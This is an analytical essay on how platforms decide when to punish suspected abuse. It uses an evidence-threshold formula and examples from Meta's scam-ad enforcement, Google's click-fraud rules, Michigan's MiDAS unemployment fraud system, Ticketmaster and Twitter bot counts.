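More suspicion would have helped the SEC, which believed Madoff when he was guilty, but it would have made things worse at the Post Office, which already disbelieved innocent people. An independent check would have helped both. The SEC could have asked DTC, and the Post Office could have compared Horizon's figures for a branch shortfall with receipts, bank records and cash deliveries. The Post Office also needed someone to look for errors in the software who was independent of the accused, of the Post Office itself, which had prosecutions to defend, and of Fujitsu, the company that ran Horizon and had an interest in protecting its product.

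After the SEC failed to catch Madoff's fraud, its Office of Inspector General recommended that examiners who had no documents from third parties contact those parties directly about important matters, such as whether trades had happened and who held the assets. The examinations office agreed to this and to the other 36 recommendations.

A platform cannot check every flag with an outside source, but before a denial closes a serious case, it can require the reviewer to write down what fact would distinguish a guilty customer from an innocent one and who other than the customer could supply it. Sometimes nobody can, as when a company promises that it has kept no copy of some data. The reviewer should then record that the suspicion remains untested, so that the next reviewer does not assume the customer was cleared.

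## How sure must a platform be before it acts?

Even after a good outside check, a reviewer usually has only a probability. In the streaming example, each account without a confirmed café had a 43% chance of being a bot. Whether that is enough for a ban depends on how much harm it would do to ban a legitimate account or leave a bot active.

Call the probability of abuse p, the cost of punishing an innocent account C_wrong, and the cost of sparing an abusive one C_miss. A platform that acts makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_wrong. A platform that does nothing has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is the cheaper choice when

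p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_wrong

Solving for p gives the evidence threshold:

p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss)

If a wrongful ban and a missed abuser are equally bad, the threshold for a ban is 50% certainty. If a wrongful ban is four times as bad, the threshold is 80%, and if it is 19 times as bad, 95%. William Blackstone's legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer implies a threshold of about 91%.

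Suppose a platform's software gives each of 1,000 advertisers a 90% chance of being a scammer. If the scores are accurate, 900 are scammers and 100 are honest. Suppose also that a ban costs an honest business $190,000 in lost sales, and that a scammer who stays takes $10,000 from victims. Banning all 1,000 would cost the honest businesses $19 million, while sparing them all would cost victims $9 million, so the platform should ban none of them. With these invented figures, a ban is justified only if the chance that an advertiser is a scammer exceeds 95%. If each scammer took $50,000 instead, that threshold would fall to about 79%. Sparing all 1,000 would then cost victims $45 million, so the platform should ban them all.

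### Meta's rules for suspected scammers

In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported that Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud, according to internal documents that Reuters obtained. By the formula, that threshold would suit a company that considers a wrongful ban 19 times as bad as a missed scammer. This is an interpretation, not Meta's stated reasoning. Engineers might also set a high threshold because they distrust their software's scores.

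The formula also doesn't specify whose losses to count. Victims bear most of the losses from a missed scammer, while Meta earned money from the ads it left up. A threshold that makes financial sense for the company may therefore be much too high for the public.

According to a 2024 document, Meta also counted flags, and blocked a small advertiser only after it had collected at least eight for promoting financial fraud. Some bigger spenders, which Meta called "High Value Accounts", could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked.

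Requiring eight flags before acting can be reasonable if each is weak evidence. Suppose 1% of advertisers are scammers and a flag is three times as likely for a scammer as for an honest business. After six flags, each based on separate evidence, the probability of fraud is 88%, and a seventh raises it to 96%. But if a flag means that a reviewer has confirmed a fraudulent ad, one or two should be enough.

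Doubt alone cannot explain why a platform would tolerate 500 strikes against an advertiser. Even if each strike were only 2% more likely for a scammer than for an honest advertiser, 500 independent strikes would raise the probability of fraud from 1% to over 99%. A better defence is that the advertiser runs many ads, because an honest company with a million ads will collect 500 strikes if the software wrongly flags one ad in 2,000. A reviewer can test that defence by dividing the strikes by the number of ads.

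Beijing Tengze Technology would have failed this test. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Meta had found that more than half of the company's ads broke the rules against deceptive practices. The company was one of Meta's 200 largest advertisers, and Meta responded by charging it more. Meta told Reuters that it later cut ties with the company but did not say when. Reuters looked for the company's headquarters and found that the listed address did not exist.

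Meta normally charged advertisers more if it suspected them of fraud but was not sure enough to ban them. Advertisers on Facebook and Instagram bid against one another to show an ad. Before each auction, Meta's software estimated the odds that a bidder was a fraudster, and likely scammers had to pay more to win. Meta's staff called this a "penalty bid". Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that in tests scam reports fell and advertising revenue dropped slightly.

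A surcharge should reduce the number of scam ads, but it may drive out honest advertisers before scammers. Suppose an honest shop earns $1.10 for each dollar it spends on ads and a scammer earns $3. If a surcharge raises the cost of the same ads to $1.50, the shop loses money and leaves, while the scammer still makes $1.50 in profit and has a reason to stay. The higher price does not protect users who see the remaining scam ads. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* also questions how reassuring a fall in scam reports is, given that Meta's own staff had found the company dismissing most of the valid ones.

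### Ads that kept running, and scams that broke no rule

A platform also has to decide whether a flagged ad stays up while it waits for human review. Meta usually takes down ads as soon as its software flags them, as Horwitz confirmed by submitting one himself. But flagged ads from its largest Chinese agency partners stayed up until a person had reviewed them, which could take days or never happen.

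Meta's staff called this "mistake prevention", and it does prevent false positives. But according to one internal document, the delay gave scammers enough time to "accomplish their objectives by gaining massive impressions". Horwitz then bought access to such accounts through smaller agencies and ran ads promising a 10% weekly return, which more than 20,000 people saw. He told everyone who responded that he was a reporter. Stone replied that in 18 months Meta's systems had blocked or removed 46 million ads from its Chinese partners, usually before anyone saw them. He added that partners with too many bad ads earned lower commissions.

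Pausing a genuine ad for a day costs the advertiser a day's sales, while leaving a scam up for a day can cost a victim their savings. Under the formula, the platform should therefore pause the ad during the review even when the probability that it is a scam is well below 95%. A slower review would strengthen the case for pausing scams but would also make each pause more expensive for honest advertisers.

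Lowering the threshold does not help a platform act against scams that its rules don't cover. In 2024, Singapore police gave Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at people there. Meta's staff found that only 23% of them, about 34, broke its written rules. The rest violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter", according to an internal presentation. These included advertisements for fake concert tickets and for jobs from companies posing as major technology firms. Rules on discounts need careful wording, because an offer of 80% off a designer brand might be a real clearance sale, but a rule against selling fake tickets would not forbid anything an honest business needs to do.

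Staff found another gap in April 2025. An account claiming to belong to Canada's prime minister had run $250,000 worth of scam cryptocurrency ads. "Current policies would not flag this account!" an internal document read. Stone said Meta had removed the ads for other reasons.

Stone also said that the documents gave "a selective view" of Meta's work against fraud. He said that user reports of scam ads had fallen 58% over 18 months and that Meta had removed many millions of scam ads that year. These replies are about Meta's overall effort, and nothing Reuters quotes from him explains why the bar was 95%.

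### What a click can prove

A reviewer who demands near-certainty may wait for evidence that cannot exist. Search engines faced this problem early, because advertisers paid them for each click. A website owner can earn more by clicking on the ads the site hosts, and a business can drain a competitor's budget by clicking on the competitor's ads. In 2006, Tuzhilin assessed Google's defences for a lawsuit over click fraud in *The Lane's Gifts v. Google Report*. He concluded that Google's efforts were reasonable, but that nobody could measure the true rate of invalid clicks.

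Google's definition of an invalid click depended on intent, because it covered clicks made by prohibited means to inflate the count. But a server log records events such as the time of a click, not the person's reasons for clicking. Tuzhilin describes a shopper who clicks on an ad, goes elsewhere, then clicks on it again for another look. The second click may be unnecessary, and the shopper may not care that the advertiser pays twice. The log would look much the same if a competitor had clicked twice to waste the advertiser's money.

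Google could identify certain kinds of bots with near-certainty, and a click that leads to a purchase is almost certainly real. For other clicks, it needed rules that a computer could apply. One kind of rule flags departures from normal behaviour, such as 100 clicks a week on an ad that usually gets four. Another specifies a pattern directly, such as two clicks in quick succession. Someone who clicks twice within a quarter of a second cannot have changed their mind about buying in between, so the second click is worthless to the advertiser. After ten seconds, the second click may be genuine. Google had to set a cutoff between those two times, and no fact about the shopper could fully justify the exact choice.

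Google avoided part of the problem by separating "invalid" clicks from "fraudulent" ones. It could decline to charge for a double-click without deciding whether the person meant any harm. A mistake cost Google the price of one click. Closing a website's advertising account was much more serious, and the owner's intent mattered in that decision.

Tuzhilin also noted that search engines had a conflict of interest, because they earned money from the invalid clicks they failed to remove. He suggested that independent auditors could check the records, though they would have no better definition of an invalid click.

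The Media Rating Council, which accredits audience measurement in the United States, has since developed standards that separate routine invalid traffic, which software can find with lists of known bots, from a sophisticated kind that requires deeper analysis and human judgment. According to PPC Land's *Invalid traffic*, a 2026 trade overview, measurement firms must also disclose how often they had enough information to decide whether traffic was valid. A firm that can judge 85 of 100 ad views must report the other 15 as unknown rather than assume they were valid. A platform could likewise count its untested flags as unknown.

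Even with common standards, measurements of invalid traffic differ widely. Integral Ad Science found a rate of about 1.2% around the 2026 football World Cup, while Lunio found 17.6% for LinkedIn in early 2026. The gap is partly because one firm measures ad views and the other measures clicks. Some of the evidence is also easy to fake, since a visitor's own computer reports which browser it is using.

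Experts also disagree about whether the checks work. In March 2025 the advertising research firm Adalytics reported that verification companies had sometimes failed to keep ads away from known bots, though it was unclear whether advertisers had paid for those views, according to AdExchanger's *Adalytics*. DoubleVerify, one of those companies, called the findings "inaccurate and misleading" in its *Statement on Adalytics’ GIVT Report* (2025). It later sued Adalytics for defamation, according to EMARKETER's *As DoubleVerify sues Adalytics for defamation, advertisers are in a tricky spot*.

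Proof of automation has also become weaker evidence of abuse, because some software now acts for real buyers, such as an AI agent that compares prices for a customer. The Media Rating Council's *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026) lists the validity of such "human-involved" agents among its unresolved grey areas. Suppose software makes 90% of fraudulent clicks and 1% of honest ones, so the likelihood ratio of automation is 90. If AI assistants come to make 30% of honest clicks, the ratio falls to three, and a reviewer will also need to know whom the software is working for.

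### Can a platform trust a score of 95%?

The formula works only if the probability is accurate. Of the advertisers that software scores at 90%, about nine in ten should turn out to be scammers. To check this, a platform needs reliable labels showing which advertisers in a sample were scammers. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) reports that reliable fraud labels arrive weeks or months late and are systematically incomplete. In one of its case studies, only about 10% of the labels were available.

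Suppose the platform confirms only a tenth of its scammers. Of the 1,000 advertisers scored as 90% certain to be scammers, 900 are scammers, but the platform would confirm 90 and record the rest as honest. An engineer who compared the scores with those records would conclude that "90% certain" meant 9%, and might adjust the software until hardly any advertisers reached the ban threshold. The platform's past failures to catch scammers would then make them even harder to catch.

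The paper proposes to strengthen weak signals, such as a faked device identity, by looking at how accounts are connected. An abuser who runs thousands of accounts has to collect the proceeds somewhere. Spreading the proceeds across many places costs money, and running fewer accounts earns less. The paper therefore predicts that its method will work even against abusers who know about it. Such links can push a group of accounts past a high threshold that no single account would reach, but the connection may be innocent, as with the chain of cafés.

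### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

The strongest case for caution comes from Michigan's unemployment office. In October 2013 it introduced MiDAS, software that looked for fraud among people who had received unemployment benefits. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a federal judge in the Eastern District of Michigan described how the software worked.

1. MiDAS compared what employers had reported with what claimants had said, and flagged discrepancies.
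2. It automatically sent the claimant a questionnaire.
3. If the claimant did not answer within 10 days online, or 14 days on paper, the agency's rules required a finding of intentional fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant wrote that the mistake was unintentional.
4. It demanded the overpaid benefits back, plus a penalty of two to four times that amount.
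5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days or pay, the state could take their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

The first step could create a false discrepancy. The agency's policy was to spread a person's earnings evenly over a period when it lacked weekly figures. Suppose someone earns $3,900 in the first six weeks of a quarter, loses the job and claims benefits for the other seven. Averaging the earnings over all 13 weeks gives $300 a week, so the claimant appears to have hidden wages in each week of unemployment.

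Failing to reply was equally weak evidence of fraud. People often received the questionnaire long after they had stopped claiming benefits and checking their accounts. Patti Jo Cahoo's benefits ended in June 2013, and the agency emailed her about a questionnaire in May 2014. A year later, because she had not replied, it found that she had committed fraud and charged her $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. She admitted that she had deleted some of the agency's emails, but an innocent person with no current claim might well do that. The form did not warn claimants that the agency would treat silence as fraud.

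MiDAS could not judge intent. A consultant had recommended that an examiner review its proposed decisions, but the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency let the software decide many cases alone until August 2015. The agency later reviewed 62,784 cases in which people had been penalized for fraud and had not appealed, and reported the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

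| Who decided the case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

An often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier review that covered only some of the cases, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. The agency later said computer errors had led it to wrongly accuse about 40,000 people, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023).

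The agency said that in most of the reversed MiDAS cases, people had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. An overpayment justifies asking for the money back, but a fourfold penalty requires proof of intent, and Michigan used the same evidence for both.

Under the formula, the evidence was far too weak to justify the penalty. About 15% of the software's fraud findings survived the review. Penalising people at a probability of 15% makes sense only if missing a fraudster is more than five times as bad as punishing an innocent person. But an innocent person who received $1,000 by mistake could owe a $4,000 penalty on top of repaying it. If the agency missed a fraudster, it could still ask for the $1,000 back as an overpayment and would lose only the penalty and its deterrent effect.

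Human involvement didn't solve the problem. Investigators may have received different kinds of cases, so the two reversal rates don't measure how much they helped. But a 44% reversal rate is still very high. The judge also found that staff could use the same logic trees as the software, which would lead them to repeat any errors in those trees.

A 95% threshold would not have helped by itself either, because MiDAS did not estimate a probability. The agency needed to test the rules before using them on everyone. A careful review of 100 randomly chosen findings would have shown that most were wrong. Testing matters more for software than for an individual examiner because software can repeat the same mistake tens of thousands of times before anyone notices.

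Michigan refunded more than $20.8 million after the review. It later paid another $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people who said the state had taken their money without giving them a fair chance to respond. A court gave the settlement final approval on 29 January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). It covered about 3,000 people (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024).

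Cahoo and three others did less well in federal court. In 2023 an appeals court ruled in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw) that two agency supervisors were immune from their claims, because the four had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took any money from them. The court did not decide whether the forms had been constitutional. A right to appeal protects people only if they learn about the accusation in time to use it.

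### A threshold for each sanction

Meta's high threshold let likely scammers stay, while Michigan punished people on almost no evidence. A single threshold between the two would not solve both problems, because the harms in the formula depend on what the platform does to the account. A milder step does less harm to an innocent customer but also prevents less abuse. Its threshold is lower whenever the harm to innocent customers falls by a larger proportion than the abuse prevented.

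The advertising example can be extended with two temporary steps. The amounts are again invented.

| Step | Cost to an honest advertiser | Harm prevented if the advertiser is a scammer | Better than doing nothing above | Best of the three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one ad for a day | $200 | $1,800 | 10% | From 10% to 30% |
| Hold the account for a week | $2,000 | $6,000 | 25% | From 30% to 98% |
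| Ban the advertiser permanently | $190,000 | $10,000 | 95% | Above 98% |

The last column differs from the one before it because a ban now has to be better than a hold, not just better than doing nothing. A platform that can hold accounts should therefore be more reluctant to ban people but much quicker to take some action.

For the 1,000 advertisers with a 90% chance of being scammers, a hold is the best step. It prevents $5.4 million of the $9 million in harm and costs the 100 honest businesses $200,000 in total. If a ban had been its only option, the platform would have done nothing.

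A hold also gives the reviewer time to collect evidence. Suppose the platform spends the week checking registered addresses, and 80% of the scammers but only 4% of the honest businesses have given a false one. The check flags 720 scammers and four honest businesses, so an advertiser with a false address has a 99.4% chance of being a scammer, which is enough for a ban. For the 276 with a real address, the probability falls to 65%, and the platform needs another check before it can ban or clear them. By contrast, Meta's higher auction prices did not by themselves produce new evidence about the advertisers who paid them.

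Google may temporarily limit how many ads a website or app can show while it assesses the traffic, according to Google's *Ad serving limits*. For apps, Google reviews the limit automatically as it continues to monitor them. The limits typically last about 30 days, according to PPC Land, and the publisher loses income in the meantime. A large publisher can absorb that loss more easily than somebody who pays the rent from a small website, so a platform may need to be more certain before it limits the smaller account. Meta's documents instead describe more tolerance for the biggest spenders.

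The effects of a hold are also reversible only for a while. Michigan returned money in 2017 that people had needed years earlier, and a refund doesn't undo a bankruptcy. If a platform keeps renewing a week-long hold without learning anything new, an honest business's losses build up until the hold has the same effect as a ban. Each hold therefore needs an end date, and an extension should require new evidence.

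Abusers also learn more from some steps than from others. The Media Rating Council warns that blocking suspicious traffic immediately lets abusers test which tricks get through, as PPC Land explains. Removing invalid clicks from the bill afterwards reveals less. But waiting works only when the platform can reverse the harm, as it can with an advertising bill but not when someone has already sent their savings to a scammer.

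The mildest step is to have someone review the file. If a review costs $20 in staff time and catching a scammer would prevent $6,000 of harm, the review is worth doing whenever the chance that the account belongs to a scammer is above about 0.3%. Most flags would meet that threshold, even where abuse is as rare as the most dangerous misuse of an AI model. Lacking enough proof for a ban is therefore a poor reason to close a file without looking for more evidence.

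## What does a platform gain or lose by acting?

The threshold formula compares the harm of a wrongful ban with the harm of a missed abuser. A company deciding in its own interest counts only the share of each harm that it will have to pay for, plus the fees it would lose by acting.

Suppose a platform knows that an advertiser is a scammer. The scammer spends $1,000 on ads and takes $5,000 from victims. Closing the account costs $50 in staff time, and other advertisers would pay $900 for the same ad space. The platform makes $1,000 if it does nothing and $850 if it acts, so tolerating the scam earns it an extra $150. If it had to refund the victims in full, doing nothing would lose it $4,000. Acting becomes more profitable once the platform expects to bear more than 3% of the victims' losses.

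That figure is low because other advertisers would buy the space. If nobody did, the platform would lose the full $1,000, and acting would pay only if it expected to bear more than 21% of the victims' losses. A platform's total revenue from scam ads therefore overstates what it would lose by removing them.

A company that bears the loss itself can make the opposite mistake and block too much. Suppose a bank must refund a $500 card fraud, earns $2 on a genuine purchase, and causes an honest customer $50 worth of trouble by blocking a payment. If the bank counts only its own money, it should block any payment with more than a 0.4% chance of fraud, but the threshold would be 9.4% if it also counted the customer's trouble.

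| Abuse | Who bears most of the harm | Who collects fees | Who pays to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam ads on a social network | Victims, and sometimes their banks | The network | The network |
| Brokers who evade ticket limits | Fans | The ticket seller, on the first sale and again on resale | The ticket seller |
| Bots that view ads | Advertisers | Websites and ad exchanges | Advertisers, who hire verification firms |
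| Bots that stream songs | Other musicians, through the shared royalty pool | The streaming service, from the bots' subscriptions | Streaming services and distributors |
| Purchases with a stolen card | The bank or shop that absorbs the charge | The bank | The bank and the shop |

Americans reported losing $2.1 billion in 2025 to scams that started on social media, according to Federal Trade Commission figures in American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout*. They reported the largest losses on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram, which all belong to Meta. Americans tricked into authorising a payment usually have little right to a refund. Honest advertisers may also lose, because they have to outbid scammers for users' attention.

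### When detecting less pays

Search engines had this conflict of interest before social networks did. *Click Fraud* (2009), by Kenneth Wilbur and Yi Zhu, models it for advertisers who bid for each click. If advertisers know exactly what share of clicks is fake, they lower their bids by that share, and the search engine's revenue does not change. If they are unsure of the share, the revenue can rise or fall.

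In a simplified example, an advertiser values a real click at $1 and pays what it thinks an average click is worth. Of 1,000 clicks, 100 are fake. If the search engine removed the fakes and the advertiser knew it, the engine would sell 900 clicks at $1 each.

| Share of clicks the advertiser thinks are fake | Price per click | Revenue if the fakes stay | Revenue if the engine removes them |
|---|---|---|---|
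| 5% | $0.95 | $950 | $900 |
| 10% (correct) | $0.90 | $900 | $900 |
| 20% | $0.80 | $800 | $900 |

The engine profits from detecting less fraud when its customers underestimate how much there is. When they estimate it correctly, the engine earns nothing extra to cover what it spends on detection. It has a reason to remove fraud only if customers overestimate the amount and it can prove that it has removed it.

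Even this discipline is weaker for scam ads, because the people who lose money do not buy the ads and so have no bids to lower. Victims can only stop trusting ads or leave the platform, and both reactions take time.

### Meta's internal figures

Meta made this calculation explicitly, according to documents obtained by Reuters. In late 2024, it projected that about 10.1% of its revenue that year, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. The category included illegal casinos and banned medical products as well as fraud. Andy Stone, Meta's spokesman, called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said the true figure was lower but declined to give it. Indicator, a publication about online deception, noted that even if the figure were much lower, Meta would still be earning billions from scams.

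According to a November 2024 document, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads with "higher legal risk", such as those impersonating a brand or public figure. Meta expected regulators to fine it up to $1 billion over scam ads, an amount these ads would earn in less than eight weeks. The document concluded that the revenue almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. It also said Meta's leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation, rather than volunteer to vet advertisers more thoroughly. Stone denied that this was company policy.

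Meta planned to cut the share of its revenue from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and to 5.8% in 2027. But it worried that an abrupt fall in this income would upset its business projections. In the first half of 2025, Meta did not allow the team that vetted suspicious advertisers to take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of total revenue, about $135 million. That is less than 4% of the $3.5 billion that the riskier scam ads brought in over a similar period. Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, but the manager in charge had written, "We have specific revenue guardrails."

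The limit counted both scam ads and honest ads that the team blocked by mistake. This gave the team a reason to be accurate, because each wrongful block used up some of its allowance. But even a team that never made a mistake would have had to stop when the allowance ran out, leaving up ads from advertisers it knew were scammers. A limit that counted only wrongful blocks would have protected honest businesses without also protecting the scammers' spending.

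Meta estimated that a more expensive option, checking every advertiser's identity, would cost about $2 billion and could eventually reduce revenue by up to 4.8%, or $7.9 billion a year at 2024 levels. A company that counted only its own costs would not spend that much to avoid an expected fine of $1 billion. Meta also calculated that possible European and British rules making it liable for users' scam losses could cost it as much as $9.3 billion. That would roughly match the cost of verification, including lost revenue, in the first year and exceed it in later years if the liability recurred.

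### The crackdown in China

China's government blocks Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to people abroad. In 2024 these companies paid Meta more than $18 billion. Meta calculated that about 19% of this, over $3 billion, came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content.

Meta set up a team to deal with the problem, and in the second half of 2024 the share fell to 9%. According to a document from late that year, the team was "asked to pause" after an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive). Meta disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on giving new Chinese advertising agencies access to its platforms. By mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%.

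Stone said that Meta had always meant the team to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure but had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. He said Meta froze approvals of new agencies again in late 2024 because of their high rates of misconduct. The documents do not show exactly what Zuckerberg said or what the change of strategy involved, so they do not prove that he traded users' safety for revenue.

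Chinese advertisers spent about $1.5 billion a month, so a fall of ten percentage points in the share spent on banned ads meant about $150 million less from those ads each month. Other bidders would have replaced some of that money. But under the limit set for 2025, the vetting team could cost Meta less than $150 million in six months, so a crackdown of this size would have been hard to repeat.

A decision in May 2025 is clearer evidence about motive. Meta's staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of rule-breaking ads in the previous month. More than three-quarters of the spending came from accounts with special protection for large agency partners. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the partners, another said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The staff instead proposed closing a small group of accounts whose ads were overwhelmingly banned ones, according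 to human reviewers. These accounts made up only $2.8 million of the spending, but the safety staff still wanted to check that colleagues responsible for advertising growth would not object. Stone said these numbers were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

### Courts and regulators in 2026

Investors who fell for one of these scams tried to make Meta pay. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss for Lack of Jurisdiction* (2026), ads on Meta's platforms falsely showed financial celebrities endorsing investment groups. Fake advisers in WhatsApp chats then told people who responded to buy shares in a Chinese company, China Liberal Education Holdings. The share price rose from $5.32 to $7.90 in about a week, then fell to 15 cents when traders learned that the scammers' partners had been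 selling a huge holding. The investors say they lost more than $300 million.

Section 230, a 1996 US law, usually protects online services from liability for what other people post. In March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg let the suit proceed because the investors alleged that Meta's AI tools had written some of the ads' false text and generated images for them. Meta also argued that it had not known about the fraud because software, not people, reviewed the ads. Seeborg rejected that defence, writing, "It was Meta's decision to use technological review tools to screen ads."

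If a company is liable only for what it knows, every flag creates a legal risk, and it may be cheaper not to look. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) criticises the judge for treating the question of what a machine "knows" too superficially. If the law made no distinction between software and staff, a company could be held responsible for knowing whatever its weakest detector had flagged, including innocent accounts.

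The investors' success ended on 11 June 2026, when Seeborg dismissed their case under a federal law that bars large class actions based on state law over misleading statements that led people to trade certain securities. The investors had avoided Section 230 by arguing that Meta had helped write the false statements, but that argument brought their case under this second law. Seeborg did not decide whether Meta had done anything wrong, and the investors may sue again on other grounds.

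Other plaintiffs have had mixed results. In March Seeborg dismissed a suit by people whom the scammers had impersonated, because they complained only that Meta's software had spread the ads. In July another judge dismissed two more investor suits for the same reason as the June case, and those investors have appealed (Mealey's, *Investors Appeal Dismissal Of SLUSA Claims Against Meta*, 2026). But in 2025 a judge let a different group of users pursue claims that Meta had broken its contract with them (MediaPost, *Judge Largely Sides Against Meta In Battle Over Scam Ads*). The lead plaintiff had lost about $49, far too little to justify suing alone.

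A government can sue a platform without showing that a particular ad caused a particular person's loss. Santa Clara County, California, sued Meta in May 2026, accusing it of knowingly profiting from billions of scam ads. Fortune (2026) reports that the county wants civil penalties, restitution for victims and a court order restraining Meta. Meta disputes the claims and says it will fight the suit, according to the Mountain View Voice.

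The most expensive threat came from the European Union on 3 December 2026. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) provisionally concludes that Meta did not properly assess the risk of scam ads or take effective measures against them. One alleged failure concerns fake accounts created to post scam ads in bulk, often automatically. The Commission wants Meta to find out who is behind its ads, make it easier to report many ads at once, and share warnings with banks.

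If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Based on 2025 revenue of about $201 billion, the maximum fine would be about $12 billion, far above the $1 billion in Meta's planning document. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, saying it had removed 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams in the past year and already used advertiser verification, among other measures (ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026)).

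### Ticketmaster and the brokers

Ticket sellers usually limit how many tickets one person can buy, but a broker can get around the limit by opening many accounts and using software to run them. In September 2025 the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its owner, Live Nation, alleging that the companies knew brokers were doing this and let them continue. According to the complaint, an internal review found that five brokers controlled 6,345 accounts and held 246,407 tickets to 2,594 events, an average of 19 tickets per broker for each event. The FTC also quoted an email in which an executive wrote that the companies "turn a blind eye as a matter of policy".

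Ticketmaster can charge a broker one fee for buying a ticket and another for reselling it, and it can also charge the fan who buys it from the broker. Suppose each fee is 20%. A fan who buys a $100 ticket directly brings in $20. If a broker buys the ticket and resells it for $200, Ticketmaster collects $20 on the first sale and $40 each from the broker and the fan on the resale, for a total of $100. Enforcing the limit would cost Ticketmaster $80 in fees if the broker would have resold the ticket there.

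Live Nation denied wrongdoing and asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the FTC had misread the Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, which Congress passed to stop people from using bots to get around ticket limits. In the company's view, the law does not target the ticket sellers that the bots attack. Whether Ticketmaster tolerated the brokers is a separate question of fact. The FTC's figures come from its complaint and remain allegations.

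### Twitter's count of its users

A company can also benefit from counting abuse in a flattering way. Before Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, Twitter told investors that fake or spam accounts made up less than 5% of its "monetizable" daily users, meaning those it could show ads to. It calculated that percentage after excluding accounts it had already recognised as bots.

Suppose a platform has 250 million active accounts and the company recognises 50 million of them as bots. It excludes those from its user count, checks a sample of the other 200 million, and estimates that 10 million are bots it had missed. It can truthfully report that 5% of the accounts it counts are bots. But if the recognised bots remain active, users share the service with 60 million bots, or 24% of all active accounts.

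Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, made a similar criticism in a 2022 disclosure to US authorities. He alleged that executives could earn bonuses of up to $10 million for increasing the number of monetizable users but had little incentive to measure bots across the whole service. He also acknowledged that Twitter had a reason to keep bots out of the monetizable count, because bots do not buy advertised products and including them would make its ads look less effective. His account implies that Twitter cared most about the bots that affected its user figures and less about the others that its users encountered.

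Twitter had dismissed Zatko in January 2022, citing poor performance, and its chief executive called his account a false narrative full of inaccuracies. The dismissal gave Zatko a possible motive to attack the company, but the effect of leaving recognised bots out of the denominator can be calculated whatever his motive.

### Who checks the checkers?

Advertisers hire verification firms partly because platforms and websites have a conflict of interest, but these firms can have one too. DoubleVerify, one of the largest, earns most of its revenue from fees based on the number of ads it measures. A firm paid this way earns more when advertisers buy more ads, whether or not the audience is human. But its customers pay for accuracy, and it would lose them if they found that it often missed bots.

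Customers cannot easily find this out, so Adalytics' 2025 report attracted attention. The research firm looked at visits by web crawlers, bots that load pages to archive them or scan them for security problems. Some openly identified themselves as bots, so they should have been easy to recognise. Adalytics found that ads still appeared on pages the crawlers loaded, including ads from brands that paid for protection against bots.

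DoubleVerify replied that Adalytics had confused two services, one that tries to stop an advertiser from bidding to show an ad to a bot and another that removes bot views from the bill after the ad has appeared. If the second service works, the advertiser need not pay for an ad shown to a crawler. Adalytics could see the ads but not the bills, so it could not tell whether advertisers had paid for these views. Matching a sample of the crawlers' visits to advertisers' invoices would show whether they had.

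DoubleVerify instead sued Adalytics for defamation. As with Wirecard, the lawsuit does not show who is right, but it makes similar research riskier for others. Customers then know less about how many bots get through and, as in the click-fraud example, a company can profit when its customers underestimate that number.

### Is money the real explanation?

A platform might fail to stop abuse because the work is difficult. Meta argued in a motion that its terms of service do not promise "the impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users (MediaPost, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026). In another filing, Facebook users told an appeals court that Meta "has the capacity to combat deceptive Facebook ads" (MediaPost, *Facebook Users To Court*, 2026).

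Scam ads are hard to stop, but that does not fully explain Meta's decisions. Consultants hired by Meta found that Chinese advertisers used stolen accounts and AI-generated identity documents, and bought access through layers of agencies that hid who they were. Verifying advertisers is expensive, and Meta's own tests showed that it immediately cut scam ads by at most 29%. Yet Meta halved the problem in China within months, from 19% to 9%. Difficulty also cannot explain why staff wanted to check that the growth team would not object before they closed accounts that reviewers had already found to be full of banned ads.

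Criminals also adapt. Meta's staff expected the advertisers behind the accounts they closed in May 2025 to switch to other accounts, and wrote that "it's likely the revenue will return". If a scammer comes back within a day, closing an account prevents only a day's harm, and a rational platform would spend less on closing accounts. The rebound in China is poor evidence that enforcement had stopped working, because it came after Meta disbanded the team and admitted new agencies, though adaptation could explain part of it.

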